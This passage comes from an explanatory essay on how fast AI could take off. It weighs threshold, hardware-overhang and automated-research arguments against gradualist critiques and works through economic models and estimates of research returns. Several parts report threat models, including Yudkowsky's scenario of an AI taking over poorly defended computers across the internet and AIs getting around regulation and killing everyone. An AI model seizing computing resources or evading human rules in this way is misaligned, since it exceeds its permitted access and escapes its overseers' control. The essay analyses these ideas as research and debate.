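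But that half supports general skill better than it supports suddenness. A well can have gently sloping sides, and AI systems might slide down over many years, each model a little more general than the last. Soares relies mainly on the human case, with all its difficulties, to argue that the change will be fast. In METR's November results, models that excelled at software did poorly on tasks needing judgment, which also points to uneven skill. Soares could rightly answer that we should expect uneven skill before the turn, but then the results can't count in his favour either.

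### Small causes with large effects

Yudkowsky often illustrates thresholds with the first nuclear reactor, which Fermi's team built from layers of uranium and graphite. Each fission caused an average of k further fissions. While k was below 1, the radiation rose each time the team pulled out a control rod, then levelled off. The uranium never changed, and the 57th layer was much like the 56th, but when k reached 1.0006, the radiation doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down.

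The example shows that smooth causes can have abrupt effects, but the reaction accelerated because fissions cause more fissions. This is a feedback loop, so the example gives little support for a jump without one. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he did not intend it as an argument by analogy.

In an AI Impacts example that doesn't involve feedback, boats may improve gradually, but at any moment a boat either can or can't reach the next island. AI might likewise improve slightly and suddenly be able to do something of enormous value. AI Impacts responds with an argument about incentives. Suppose a gun that fires at just over 500 metres a second were a hundred times as useful as one that fires at just under. Gunmakers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Guns might suddenly become faster, but they wouldn't suddenly become much better value because the faster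 gun would also cost far more.

This reply assumes that the gunmakers know where the threshold is. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows what made humans generally intelligent, so nobody can tell how close an AI is to that point. A company won't pay extra to reach a threshold it doesn't know about. The argument from an unknown threshold therefore holds up better against AI Impacts' criticism than most of the other arguments do, although our ignorance is no reason to think that such a threshold exists or is near.

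A related argument is that the threshold lies at human ability. In a world where people do most of the thinking, an AI's value might jump from little to a great deal as it goes from slightly worse than a person to slightly better. AI Impacts replies that people's skills vary widely and that AI overtakes them at different tasks at different times, so there is no single moment when AI overtakes people.

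One argument for a jump is that an AI must be good enough at every part of a job to replace a person completely, and by then it may be far better than the person at most parts. AI Impacts answers that people can usually use the AI earlier for the parts it does well, as drivers use computers to navigate. It concedes that this doesn't work for every strength, because a human driver can't use the speed of a computer that thinks fast but drives unsafely. If a person has to do 10% of a job at the old pace, AI can make the whole job at most ten times faster. If the person's share is 1%, the limit is a hundred times, and with no human share it depends only on the machines. Speed may therefore jump when the last human step disappears. The argument holds in part, for work where people are the slowest step and an AI can eventually do without them.

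### Spare hardware

*Why we need friendly AI* (2014), an article in the philosophy journal *Think*, describes a "computing overhang", which could arise if computers keep getting cheaper while nobody can work out the software for general intelligence. When somebody does work it out, the world will already have huge amounts of computing power to run it on. People could copy the AI across these machines until AIs outnumbered humans, and each might think thousands of times faster than a person.

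In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI running on a thousand processors that improves so slowly that its current plans would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or legally rents more. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it improve only ten times faster, its plans would take five years instead of fifty. Hominid brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, whereas a successful AI might spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

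AI Impacts thinks this argument is confused. Almost any software costs far more to write than to copy, yet new programs rarely cause a jump, because each replaces a slightly worse program that was already running on the same machines. Spare hardware could make an existing jump larger, but it is hard to see how it could create one. If AGI follows an AI that is almost as good, that earlier AI will already have used the spare hardware.

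The computers used to train a large model can run many copies of it once training ends. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per adjustable value in the model for each word fragment in the training text, while running the model takes about two for each fragment it reads or writes. A cluster that trained a model on 10 trillion fragments in 100 days could therefore process about 30 trillion in the next 100 days, if nothing else slowed it down. At ten fragments a second each, that is about 350,000 copies working around the clock. The company would have a large new workforce as soon as training ended, but it could already have run a similar number of copies of the previous model, so the size of any jump depends on how much better the new model is.

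### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom combines several of these ideas in one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If 100 researchers work on an AI, and raising its score by one point takes ten researcher-years, the score rises by ten points a year. A discovery that cuts the effort to one researcher-year per point raises the rate to 100 points a year, so one year brings as much progress as ten did before. The score rises much faster, but it does not jump unless the new gains are available almost immediately.

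*Superintelligence 6*, Grace's 2014 guide to this chapter for an online reading group, lists the ways Bostrom thinks recalcitrance could be low. Researchers might find one last key insight when everything else is ready. An AI might read the whole internet and quickly learn what people know, or its owners might buy more hardware. Recalcitrance could also drop when a quickly improving method overtakes a slowly improving one that had been ahead, because the best available AI will then start to improve faster.

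Bostrom expects optimization power to rise too, first because a human-level AI would attract money and researchers, and then because the AI would help with the work. "Crossover" is his term for the point at which the system itself drives most of its further improvement. He concludes that the step from human level to superintelligence will probably take between minutes and years, though he doesn't rule out decades.

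The equation is true by definition, so the case for fast progress depends on the claims about its two parts, which Grace found weak. She asked why an AI able to read very fast would reach human level without having already read most of the internet, and why its developers would have left cheap, useful hardware unused. A last key insight is possible, but she thought such insights were rare on a large scale and that the same possibility could be raised about any project.

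Grace also used renewable energy to test whether more money speeds up research. Government funding rose steeply around 1980 and later fell, but she found surprisingly little relation between funding and the measures of progress, some of which were almost straight lines. This is only one field, and money may do more for AI, where it directly buys computing power. Still, Bostrom's argument needs numbers for both parts of his ratio, and the chapter doesn't provide them.

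### What people could observe beforehand

Each argument suggests signs that researchers could look for before a jump, though its supporters don't always promise that the signs will appear.

| Argument | Signs that would support it | Signs that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees and humans | Modest increases in size bring important abilities that nobody trained for | Abilities grow in step with size and training |
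| Missing piece | AIs fail at many kinds of long task for the same reason, and workarounds help little | Failures have many unrelated causes, or workarounds recover most of the loss |
| Sharp left turn | Training in one field starts to produce large gains in distant ones | Each field continues to need its own training |
| Spare hardware | The best AIs use a small share of the computing power their makers could obtain | Makers already use nearly all they can get |
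| Falling recalcitrance | The same effort buys more progress each year | Rising effort buys the same progress |

Yudkowsky and Soares warn against relying on such signs. METR's time horizon has risen smoothly, but they point out that what AIs can do in practice can change abruptly even while a measure rises smoothly. Soares admits that, inconveniently, people who doubt his view now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late, because he expects little new evidence before the sharp left turn. He names some things that could change his mind, including a technical understanding of intelligence, or AIs passing certain levels of capability without the turn happening. But he says he would have to recognise those levels when he saw them, which makes his prediction hard to test.

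On the book's website, he and Yudkowsky say that the possibility of a jump is a reason to act before AI matches people at everything. Their main argument, that superintelligence would kill everyone, doesn't depend on how quickly it arrives. Anyone who accepts that the threshold's position is unknown has some reason to agree about acting early, even if they think a jump is unlikely.

### Arguments older than large language models

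Most of these arguments date from before developers built general-purpose AI by training ever larger networks. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote about an AI that rewrites its own source code. A reader commented under his post *Hard Takeoff* that the code of a working AI would probably be small and already efficient, while the mind would consist of a vast number of learned connections that the AI would struggle to reorganise. This is a fair description of today's models. They can still help to design better successors, but training those successors takes time and a lot of computing power.

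Large models weaken the overhang argument most. Developers now train them on much of the internet's text and some of the world's largest computing clusters, so they use up both of Bostrom's reserves before AI reaches human level, as Grace expected. A new method that needed far less computing power could bring the overhang back, and many more chips would be available than in 2008.

Growth in model size also tests one version of the chimpanzee argument. *If Anyone Builds It* puts GPT-2 at 1.5 billion adjustable values and cites an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. That 1,200-fold increase equals about five successive fourfold increases, each as large as the difference in size between a chimpanzee's brain and a human's. The models became much more useful, but none of these increases produced anything like the gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans, so a fourfold increase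 in size is not enough by itself. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, and say that AI may need an entirely different design and a decade of research.

In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that progress in AI had always depended mostly on software, and he thought it pointless to predict AI from the growth of computing power. That view has held up poorly, because capability has since generally risen with compute, as forecasters who extrapolate from compute assume. A small team with a clever idea is therefore less likely to leap past everyone else, since it would also need an enormous computing cluster.

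The arguments from a missing piece and an unknown threshold still largely stand. Scaling has produced steady gains on many tests, but it can't show that no further ingredient exists. Whether some of those gains were abrupt is a question for the historical evidence. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky also expected a discontinuity when an AI understands AI research well enough to do it as human researchers do. That threshold is much easier to locate, because companies can test for it directly by giving their models AI research to do.

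## The view that AI doing AI research will compress years of progress into months

An AI that could do AI research as well as people would help build its successor, which would be an even better researcher. Some researchers expect this loop to compress years of progress into months. Their argument doesn't depend on a hidden threshold or a missing ingredient, because each AI could be only modestly better than the last. The claim is mostly about takeoff, but it also matters for timelines. If AI masters AI research before most other intellectual work, the loop could start before AGI exists and make it arrive sooner.

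### Good's argument and its hidden premise

The British statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an explosion would then "clearly occur". The best-known form of the argument is in his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

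Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural networks and to learn by reinforcement, which describes today's leading systems fairly well. He was less accurate about the timing. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes his forecast that such a machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. That error doesn't show whether he was right about what would happen once one arrived.

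As Good stated it, the argument covers only the creation of the second machine. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that an explosion requires the process to repeat, with the second AI creating a third, and so on. Good's definition doesn't guarantee that the gains will stay large. If the first machine is 10% better than its human designers, its successor is 5% better again, the next 2.5%, and the gains keep halving, then every machine is better than the last, but the series levels off about 21% above human level. If each gain stays at 10%, the fiftieth machine is more than 100 times as good as people. Good's argument therefore depends on an unstated premise, that each improvement makes the next at least as easy.

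Good did guess at the cost of the first step, from human-level to ultraintelligent machines. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. His guess did not cover the cost of the step after that.

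In an example Ord retells, the early AI researcher Ray Solomonoff worked out in 1985 what would happen if AI took over the research that makes computers faster. Computers had been doubling in speed about every two years. With AI doing the research, each doubling would make the researchers twice as fast and so halve the time to the next doubling. If the first took two years, the speed would become infinite after four. But chipmakers have needed more and more researchers to keep up the old pace, because each doubling was harder than the last. Researchers who think twice as fast will not finish in half the time if the problem has also become harder, so doublings will come sooner only if the researchers' speed grows faster than the difficulty.

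### A workforce instead of a single genius

The most prominent recent statement of the argument is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Two other co-authors, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, had asked in a 2025 paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, whether better software alone could drive such an explosion.

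Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. In their account, AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and this workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. AI only has to match expert researchers for the explosion to start, because a company can run a great many copies, whereas Good's machine had to surpass every human.

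Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing capacity for AI to do the work of 20 million researchers, though they allow for the figure to be ten times too high or too low. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate starts from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. Chan and colleagues divide this by 500,000, roughly the number of tokens models produced per attempt in one benchmark of AI research tasks. Attempts lasted up to eight hours, which they count as a researcher's working day.

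This estimate leaves no computing power for OpenAI's customers. It also assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's models, which may be optimistic, since developers often get better answers by letting a model compute for longer. But the workforce would be very large even if the estimate were 100 times too high.

Chan and colleagues expect companies to automate AI research before most other work. AI research happens mostly on computers, many of its results are easy to measure, and the companies have unmatched data on how their own staff do it. The first company to automate it would also gain a large advantage over its competitors. Chan and colleagues extrapolate METR's time horizons to suggest, tentatively, that by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects that last months. Research would still not be fully automated if AI remained unable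 to do some parts of it, such as judging which questions are worth asking.

### Why software loops are quicker than hardware loops

AI could also improve itself by designing better chips, but manufacturing them and building data centres to hold them takes years. Software improvements avoid this delay because a company can use a better model to develop the next one almost immediately, on the computers it already owns. For this reason, Eth and Davidson, and later Chan and colleagues, concentrate on an explosion driven by software alone.

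Software here includes training methods, data, scaffolding and the way research is organised, as well as code. Some of these are much faster to improve than others. According to Ord, replacing the most advanced chipmaking process might take decades, improving the main training run takes months, and improving the scaffolding around a model can take seconds. He doubts that the shortest improvement loops could produce an intelligence explosion by themselves, since an AI that keeps rewriting its scaffolding without changing the underlying model would probably soon run out of improvements.

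Software has been improving quickly even with people doing most of the research. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of this. If all the savings went into running more AI researchers, their number would grow 100-fold in eight months to just over two years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

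### When the loop speeds up

A growing research workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because the remaining ideas may be harder to find. Economists weigh these two effects with a model that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain technological progress in whole economies. Several researchers have since applied it to AI.

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, or how much an AI can do with a given amount of compute. If new methods let developers do the same work with half the compute, A doubles. Let L be the amount of research labour and A′ the rate at which A rises. Leaving out a constant for the productivity of each researcher, the model is:

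A′ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice they repeat each other's work and wait for each other's results. With a λ of 0.6, doubling their number multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

The exponent β (unrelated to the β in METR's curve) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the rate of progress into a growth rate:

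A′ / A = L^λ / A^β

With a β of 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that the same team can achieve to 2^−0.4, or about 76%, of what it was, so a team that never grows makes slower and slower progress. This matches the history of fields such as agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, where keeping growth steady has taken more and more researchers.

Now suppose AI does all the research. The amount of labour is the compute available to run AI researchers, C, multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it:

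L = C × A

Putting this into the previous equation gives:

A′ / A = C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If C stays fixed, only A can change the growth rate. Each time A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the harder problems divide it by 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β, which economists call the returns to research effort, is greater than 1. If r equals 1, the two effects cancel and AI keeps improving at a constant percentage rate. If r is less than 1, AI keeps improving, but its growth rate falls.

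This makes Good's unstated premise precise. Even if each new idea is harder to find than the last, the intelligence explosion will still happen if the workforce grows fast enough to compensate.

Ord instead uses r for the exponent on A in the equation for A′. Once AI does the research, that exponent is 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 as Chan and colleagues define it and 1.2 as Ord does. Both pass 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise the two numbers aren't interchangeable.

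### A worked example

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then r is 1.5. When software efficiency doubles, the number of AI researchers also doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.52. The remaining problems are harder, which multiplies it by 0.76. Efficiency therefore grows about 1.15 times as fast as before, and the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long. If the first doubling takes ten months, the second takes 8.7 months and the third takes 7.6.

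The acceleration is easy to miss at first. The pace reaches ten times its starting level after about 17 doublings of software efficiency, which together last about seven times as long as the first, or 70 months in this example. The first five doublings take more than half of that time and only double the pace. By the end, the software is more than 100,000 times as efficient as at the start.

The ratio λ/β determines whether growth accelerates, but the difference λ − β determines how much it accelerates with each doubling. Two pairs of exponents with the same ratio can therefore produce very different speeds, and a takeoff can last for years even when r is well above 1.

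### How researchers have estimated r

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) covers computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models.

The method relies on a condition for steady growth. As ideas get harder to find, research effort must rise just fast enough to compensate. In the model, this happens when r, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, equals λ/β. If efficiency doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, r would be 1.5.

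Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the papers published in each area every year. They measured results using earlier estimates of how quickly software efficiency had grown. These estimates gave only one average growth rate for each area, so Ho and Whitfill used Bayesian statistics, which combine data with starting assumptions about what values are plausible. They chose assumptions under which steady exponential growth was the typical outcome.

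The results are very uncertain. For language models, the 90% interval for r runs from 1.07 to 3.21. In the other two areas, the intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71, so they include values at which progress would slow down. Ho and Whitfill conclude that a software explosion is plausible and hard to rule out. Chan and colleagues write that the evidence suggests diminishing returns would not prevent one, though they too call the data limited.

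Counting papers is a poor way to measure research effort. Language models use residual connections, an idea that owes much to work in computer vision, yet a count of language papers leaves that work out. Adding every vision paper would be no better, since most are unrelated to language models. A paper count also misses much of the work inside companies that train models without publishing the results.

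Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Staff numbers grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language models tripled each year. Compute was roughly two thirds of research spending, so it gets two thirds of the weight. These figures give an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. But OpenAI also used ideas from universities, where staff and compute probably grew more slowly, and counting that work would push r back up.

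The data also come from a period when companies were rapidly adding compute, and some inventions help mainly at large scale. The transformer, for instance, gives large gains in big training runs and fairly small gains in small ones. Crediting all of these gains to better ideas overestimates r for a loop that runs on a fixed stock of computers. If such a loop also needs those computers for experiments, Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction divides every estimate by three, which puts them all below 1.

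Other errors go in the opposite direction. Most estimates cover only the initial training of models and ignore gains from later training and better tools, so they may understate how much each researcher contributes. These biases don't obviously cancel, and nobody knows how large they are. The data show little more than that r could be above or below 1, so Ho and Whitfill want experiments, such as giving researchers compute budgets of randomly chosen sizes and seeing how much each group discovers.

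### Ten times the pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how fast an explosion might go. Averaging over the three areas, they get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference of 0.39 means that each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software now takes to double the efficiency of training. Progress would be ten times as fast as today's after about 8.5 doublings, or roughly 17 months from the start of full automation, and AI would then make a year's worth of today's progress in about five weeks.

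The weak part of this calculation is λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by about 2.6, as if they helped each other far more than they got in each other's way. Jones's model normally limits λ to at most 1, and Ho and Whitfill themselves call an exponent above 1 unrealistic. They hope the ratio of λ to β is still about right, even though the data can't determine the two exponents separately. This is reasonable, since λ = 1.40 with β = 1.01 fits a single steady trend about as well as λ = 0.60 with β = 0.43, which has nearly the same ratio. However, the 17-month estimate depends on the difference between λ and β, which can't be determined from the trend.

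Here is the same calculation with r held at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, but with lower values of λ:

| λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Gain in efficiency by the time the pace is tenfold | Time to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 76% | 370-fold | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 82% | 3,900-fold | 23 months |
| 0.60 | 89% | nearly a million-fold | 37 months |

In the bottom row, the explosion takes more than twice as long and needs software to become nearly a million times more efficient. Nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible on a fixed stock of computers. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits, so a slower explosion is more likely to end before the pace has increased tenfold.

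The length of the first doubling also matters. Ho and Whitfill assume that software for language models improves threefold each year, which implies a doubling time of about 7.6 months. With the original exponents, that would lengthen the 17 months to 29. But if software has been improving faster than that, their estimate of r for language models is probably too low, so the slower figure isn't simply a more cautious choice.

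The model must also break down at some point, because with Chan and colleagues' numbers, efficiency becomes infinite about two months after the pace reaches ten times today's. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. He compares the model to exponential growth in biology, which can describe the early spread of a population very well but fails once the population runs out of room. The model has mostly been tested on economies that grow by a few percent a year, so its predictions for an AI workforce that doubles every few months go far beyond the evidence.

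### Years into months even if r is below 1

Progress can be much faster than today's without continuing to accelerate. Ord notes that if automation made AI research ten times as fast and then had no further effect, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade. The value of r determines what happens after this initial increase in speed.

The 17-month calculation starts at today's pace, so it leaves out the increase in research labour from full automation, which Chan and colleagues expect to provide the equivalent of millions of researchers. With a λ of 0.6, about 46 times as much research labour would be enough for a tenfold speedup, if experiments and other steps could keep up.

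Suppose this happens and r is only 0.8, so the loop gradually weakens. The first doubling of efficiency takes two weeks instead of 4.5 months, and each later one takes about 11% longer than the last. Six doublings would still take less than four months, compared with 27 months at today's pace. An r below 1 therefore rules out continued acceleration, but AI could still make two years of progress in a few months.

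Such a burst could look like a jump to people outside the company, even if every step in it was small. A company that released a new model every six months while working at ten times today's pace would put five years of progress, at today's pace, into each release. Ord warns that society would then lose its chance to learn from the weaker models. The gap between companies would also widen, because a competitor three months behind would lack what now takes two and a half years to achieve.

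### Cheaper labour or smarter AI

Good imagined machines that were cleverer than people, but this model describes AI researchers that become more numerous because each needs less computing power. If A rises 100-fold, a company can run 100 times as many AIs on the same computers, even if none is more intelligent than before. Ord suggests calling this an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion".

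The equation L = C × A is exact only if A measures how efficiently an AI runs. Chan and colleagues also consider the case where A measures how efficiently developers can train an AI of a given ability. More efficient training then produces more capable AI instead of more copies, so they have to assume that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. They call this assumption potentially questionable, but the existing estimates of r all use training efficiency.

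Ord regards the labour model as something like a lower bound, because an AI workforce could also work on making AI smarter, and presumably would whenever that helped more than making it cheaper. But the bound holds only if the AIs can already do every part of the research. Ho and Whitfill observe that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably make little difference to the world. Similarly, a million AIs that all lack judgment about which experiments matter would run many useless ones.

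It isn't clear how adding intelligence to the model would change r. One brilliant researcher may achieve what no number of mediocre ones could, in which case small gains in intelligence would speed up research a great deal. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would make r lower.

Intelligence has no natural unit, so researchers who disagree about whether AI is getting smarter at an accelerating rate may be measuring the same progress on different scales. Chess players' Elo ratings, for example, are a logarithmic measure of strength. A program that gains 50 points every year improves linearly by its rating, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about a third each year.

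Greater efficiency may also do little to help AI with work that a computer can't grade. Ord doubts that present methods would succeed at such work even with unlimited compute. Even a complete labour explosion could therefore leave AI far ahead of people at mathematics and programming without producing AGI.

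## The view that change will be gradual or held back

People who doubt both a hidden threshold and a runaway research loop expect very different futures, though they are often grouped together as sceptics. Paul Christiano and Robin Hanson expect progress without sudden jumps, but think it could still transform the world economy within about a decade once under way. The AI researcher François Chollet, the philosopher David Thorstad, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and Ege Erdil have each described something that should slow AI down.

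### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues that AI that is "merely very powerful" will already have changed the world by the time anyone builds something stronger. It assumes that a slightly worse version of almost anything people want to build is easier to make, so somebody will build that version first. It also assumes that a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would be nearly as useful.

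Christiano also made this argument in terms of money. If a company can raise enough to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much to train one that would radically transform the world, and earned enormous profits for those six months. Investors are unlikely to ignore that opportunity. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. He accepts that there is a feedback loop, but expects it to start weakly, because AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is great at it.

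To make the dispute testable, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year. Here are two invented paths:

| Year | Growth on a gradual path | Growth on a sudden path |
|---|---|---|
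| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 25% | 3% |
| 4 | 50% | 3% |
| Total over four years | 117% | 13% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The gradual path counts as a slow takeoff, even though it goes from nearly ordinary growth to a doubling economy in five years. The growth Christiano calls "slow" would be faster than any in economic history. In research for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo looked for past cases that would have failed a version of the test because output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. The three centuries after 1300 almost qualified, and output had been falling before them.

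Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay in writing, and Yudkowsky answered it section by section. He accepted that every powerful system has precursors, but denied that the precursors have a proportionate effect. For example, he said, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also expected regulation to keep weaker AIs from showing up in economic statistics. He pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the wait was bureaucracy. He therefore expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI could get around the rules, and that AI to kill everyone.

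Events since then support Christiano's first premise better than his second. Companies have released long series of language models, and nearly every model had a slightly weaker predecessor. But AI that can do a working week of programming has not yet moved world economic growth far from its usual rate. Yudkowsky predicted this, though the first year or two of gradual change would look the same.

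Astral Codex Ten reported that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a 1 in 3 chance. He has since become much more worried about the near future. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he now sees a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. That would leave no time for world output to double over four years beforehand. The takeoff could still count as slow by his test, but only if superintelligence took years to affect world output.

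### Many small improvements in many firms

Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thinks ability comes from many separate improvements, most of them small, which many firms develop and sell to each other. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that even insect intelligence consists largely of doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings. On this view, one clever idea can't put a single AI project ahead of everyone else, for the same reason that one invention doesn't let a single company outgrow the world economy.

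Hanson (2019) calls progress "lumpy" when it comes in a few big pieces. In *How lumpy AI services?*, he recalls that Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to dominate each industry, until a few giant firms ran everything. That didn't happen, and he thinks fears of a single dominant AI may repeat the mistake. He also argues that an intelligence explosion requires several unusual things at once. An AI would have to find a much faster way to improve itself, and the method would have to work on a very wide range of tasks and keep working through many orders of magnitude of improvement.

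Hanson still expects large changes. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later summary of his position, in which the world economy now doubles about every fifteen years and will probably go through a transition lasting roughly a decade, sometime in the next few centuries. After that, it may double every few months. Doubling every three months would be 60 times as fast as today. But Hanson regards innovations as tiny compared with the whole economy, so he expects the transition to involve much more than one laboratory.

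Since 2008, Hanson's argument that no single insight will be decisive has held up better than his argument that the benefits will be spread across many firms. Today's models come from many improvements in data, training methods, chips and scaffolding. But a few companies combine these improvements in general-purpose systems, and the same model can write software, prove theorems and draft a contract. Hanson expected something more like a market of specialised tools. He also expected the great transition to come from copying human brains into computers, but Astral Codex Ten notes that machine learning has advanced much faster than that technology.

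### Intelligence and its surroundings

Chollet's essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) argues that a mind is adapted to a particular body and environment, so intelligence is not a quantity inside a brain or machine that can simply be turned up. A human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea, for example, might not survive for long. Chollet also argues that most of what people can do depends on language, books, tools and other people, so a machine with a better "brain" would still have to wait for the civilisation around it to advance.

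His other argument is based on science, which already improves itself. Physicists, for example, use computers that earlier physics made possible. Yet Chollet thought physics progressed about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, despite a huge increase in the number of researchers. He argued that each discovery helps with later ones, but the remaining problems are harder and large fields are more difficult to coordinate, so exponentially growing effort produces only steady progress.

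This is a useful correction to Good's argument, which takes for granted that a clever enough machine can design a better one. But the comparison with science leaves out the most important part of the loop, which is that progress in AI could itself supply more researchers. Discoveries in physics have never done this. Governments and universities had to recruit the extra researchers, and training each one took more than twenty years. We therefore can't tell from the history of science whether an automated workforce would grow fast enough to make up for problems getting harder.

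The argument from surroundings is also weaker than it was. Yudkowsky replied to Chollet by citing the moon landings, which show that some kinds of skill transfer to new surroundings. Chollet later defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, and created the ARC-AGI tests to measure it with unfamiliar puzzles. When OpenAI's o3 model did well on the first version in December 2024, he called the result a "step-function increase" in capability. GPT-6 Astra, using software that preserved its reasoning, scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that AI can now handle at least some surroundings it wasn't trained for. However, a small puzzle world is much easier to learn than a hospital or a factory.

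### Thorstad on growth that has to last

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, is the most systematic academic case against an intelligence explosion. Its target is the claim that AI will improve at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave people far behind. Thorstad thinks this claim needs strong evidence because it is so extraordinary, and gives four further reasons for doubt:

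- Good ideas become harder to find. Keeping up the pace of chip improvement took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.
- A process with several necessary steps can go no faster than its slowest step, however much the others improve.
- Physical limits eventually apply, for example to the size of a transistor and the energy a computer needs.
- Growth in the inputs may not produce equal growth in intelligence. In chess and weather forecasting, computing power has grown exponentially while performance has risen roughly in a straight line.

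The last point depends heavily on the choice of scale, since chess ratings are logarithmic. The first point is sounder, but Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, published after Thorstad's paper, already account for it. Some of those estimates are above 1 and others below.

Thorstad therefore shows that an explosion isn't the default, and that people who predict one have to argue for each step. His arguments don't show that the growth would stop early, or rule out a shorter burst that fades after a few months. He has continued to defend his view on his blog, *Reflective Altruism*, as part of a wider argument that people exaggerate the risk of human extinction.

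### Invention is not adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor focus less on the growth of AI capability than on its consequences. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep control of, and they expect laws, firms and habits to shape its effects as much as the technology does. The word does not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

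"AI as Normal Technology" separates three activities that forecasts often merge. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person or a firm to use a product. Diffusion, the paper's term for the resulting changes in organisations, laws and customs, comes after that. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first, and most of the benefit came decades later, when they redesigned whole factories around electric power. Monthly improvements to a model can't shorten such a delay by much if it comes from the building, the staff or the regulator.

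Narayanan and Kapoor describe their forecast as a median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They expect people to spend more and more of their working time supervising AI, and they consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They decline to forecast what happens once AI is far more advanced than it is today, much as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have predicted computers. They don't predict that progress will stop at that point.

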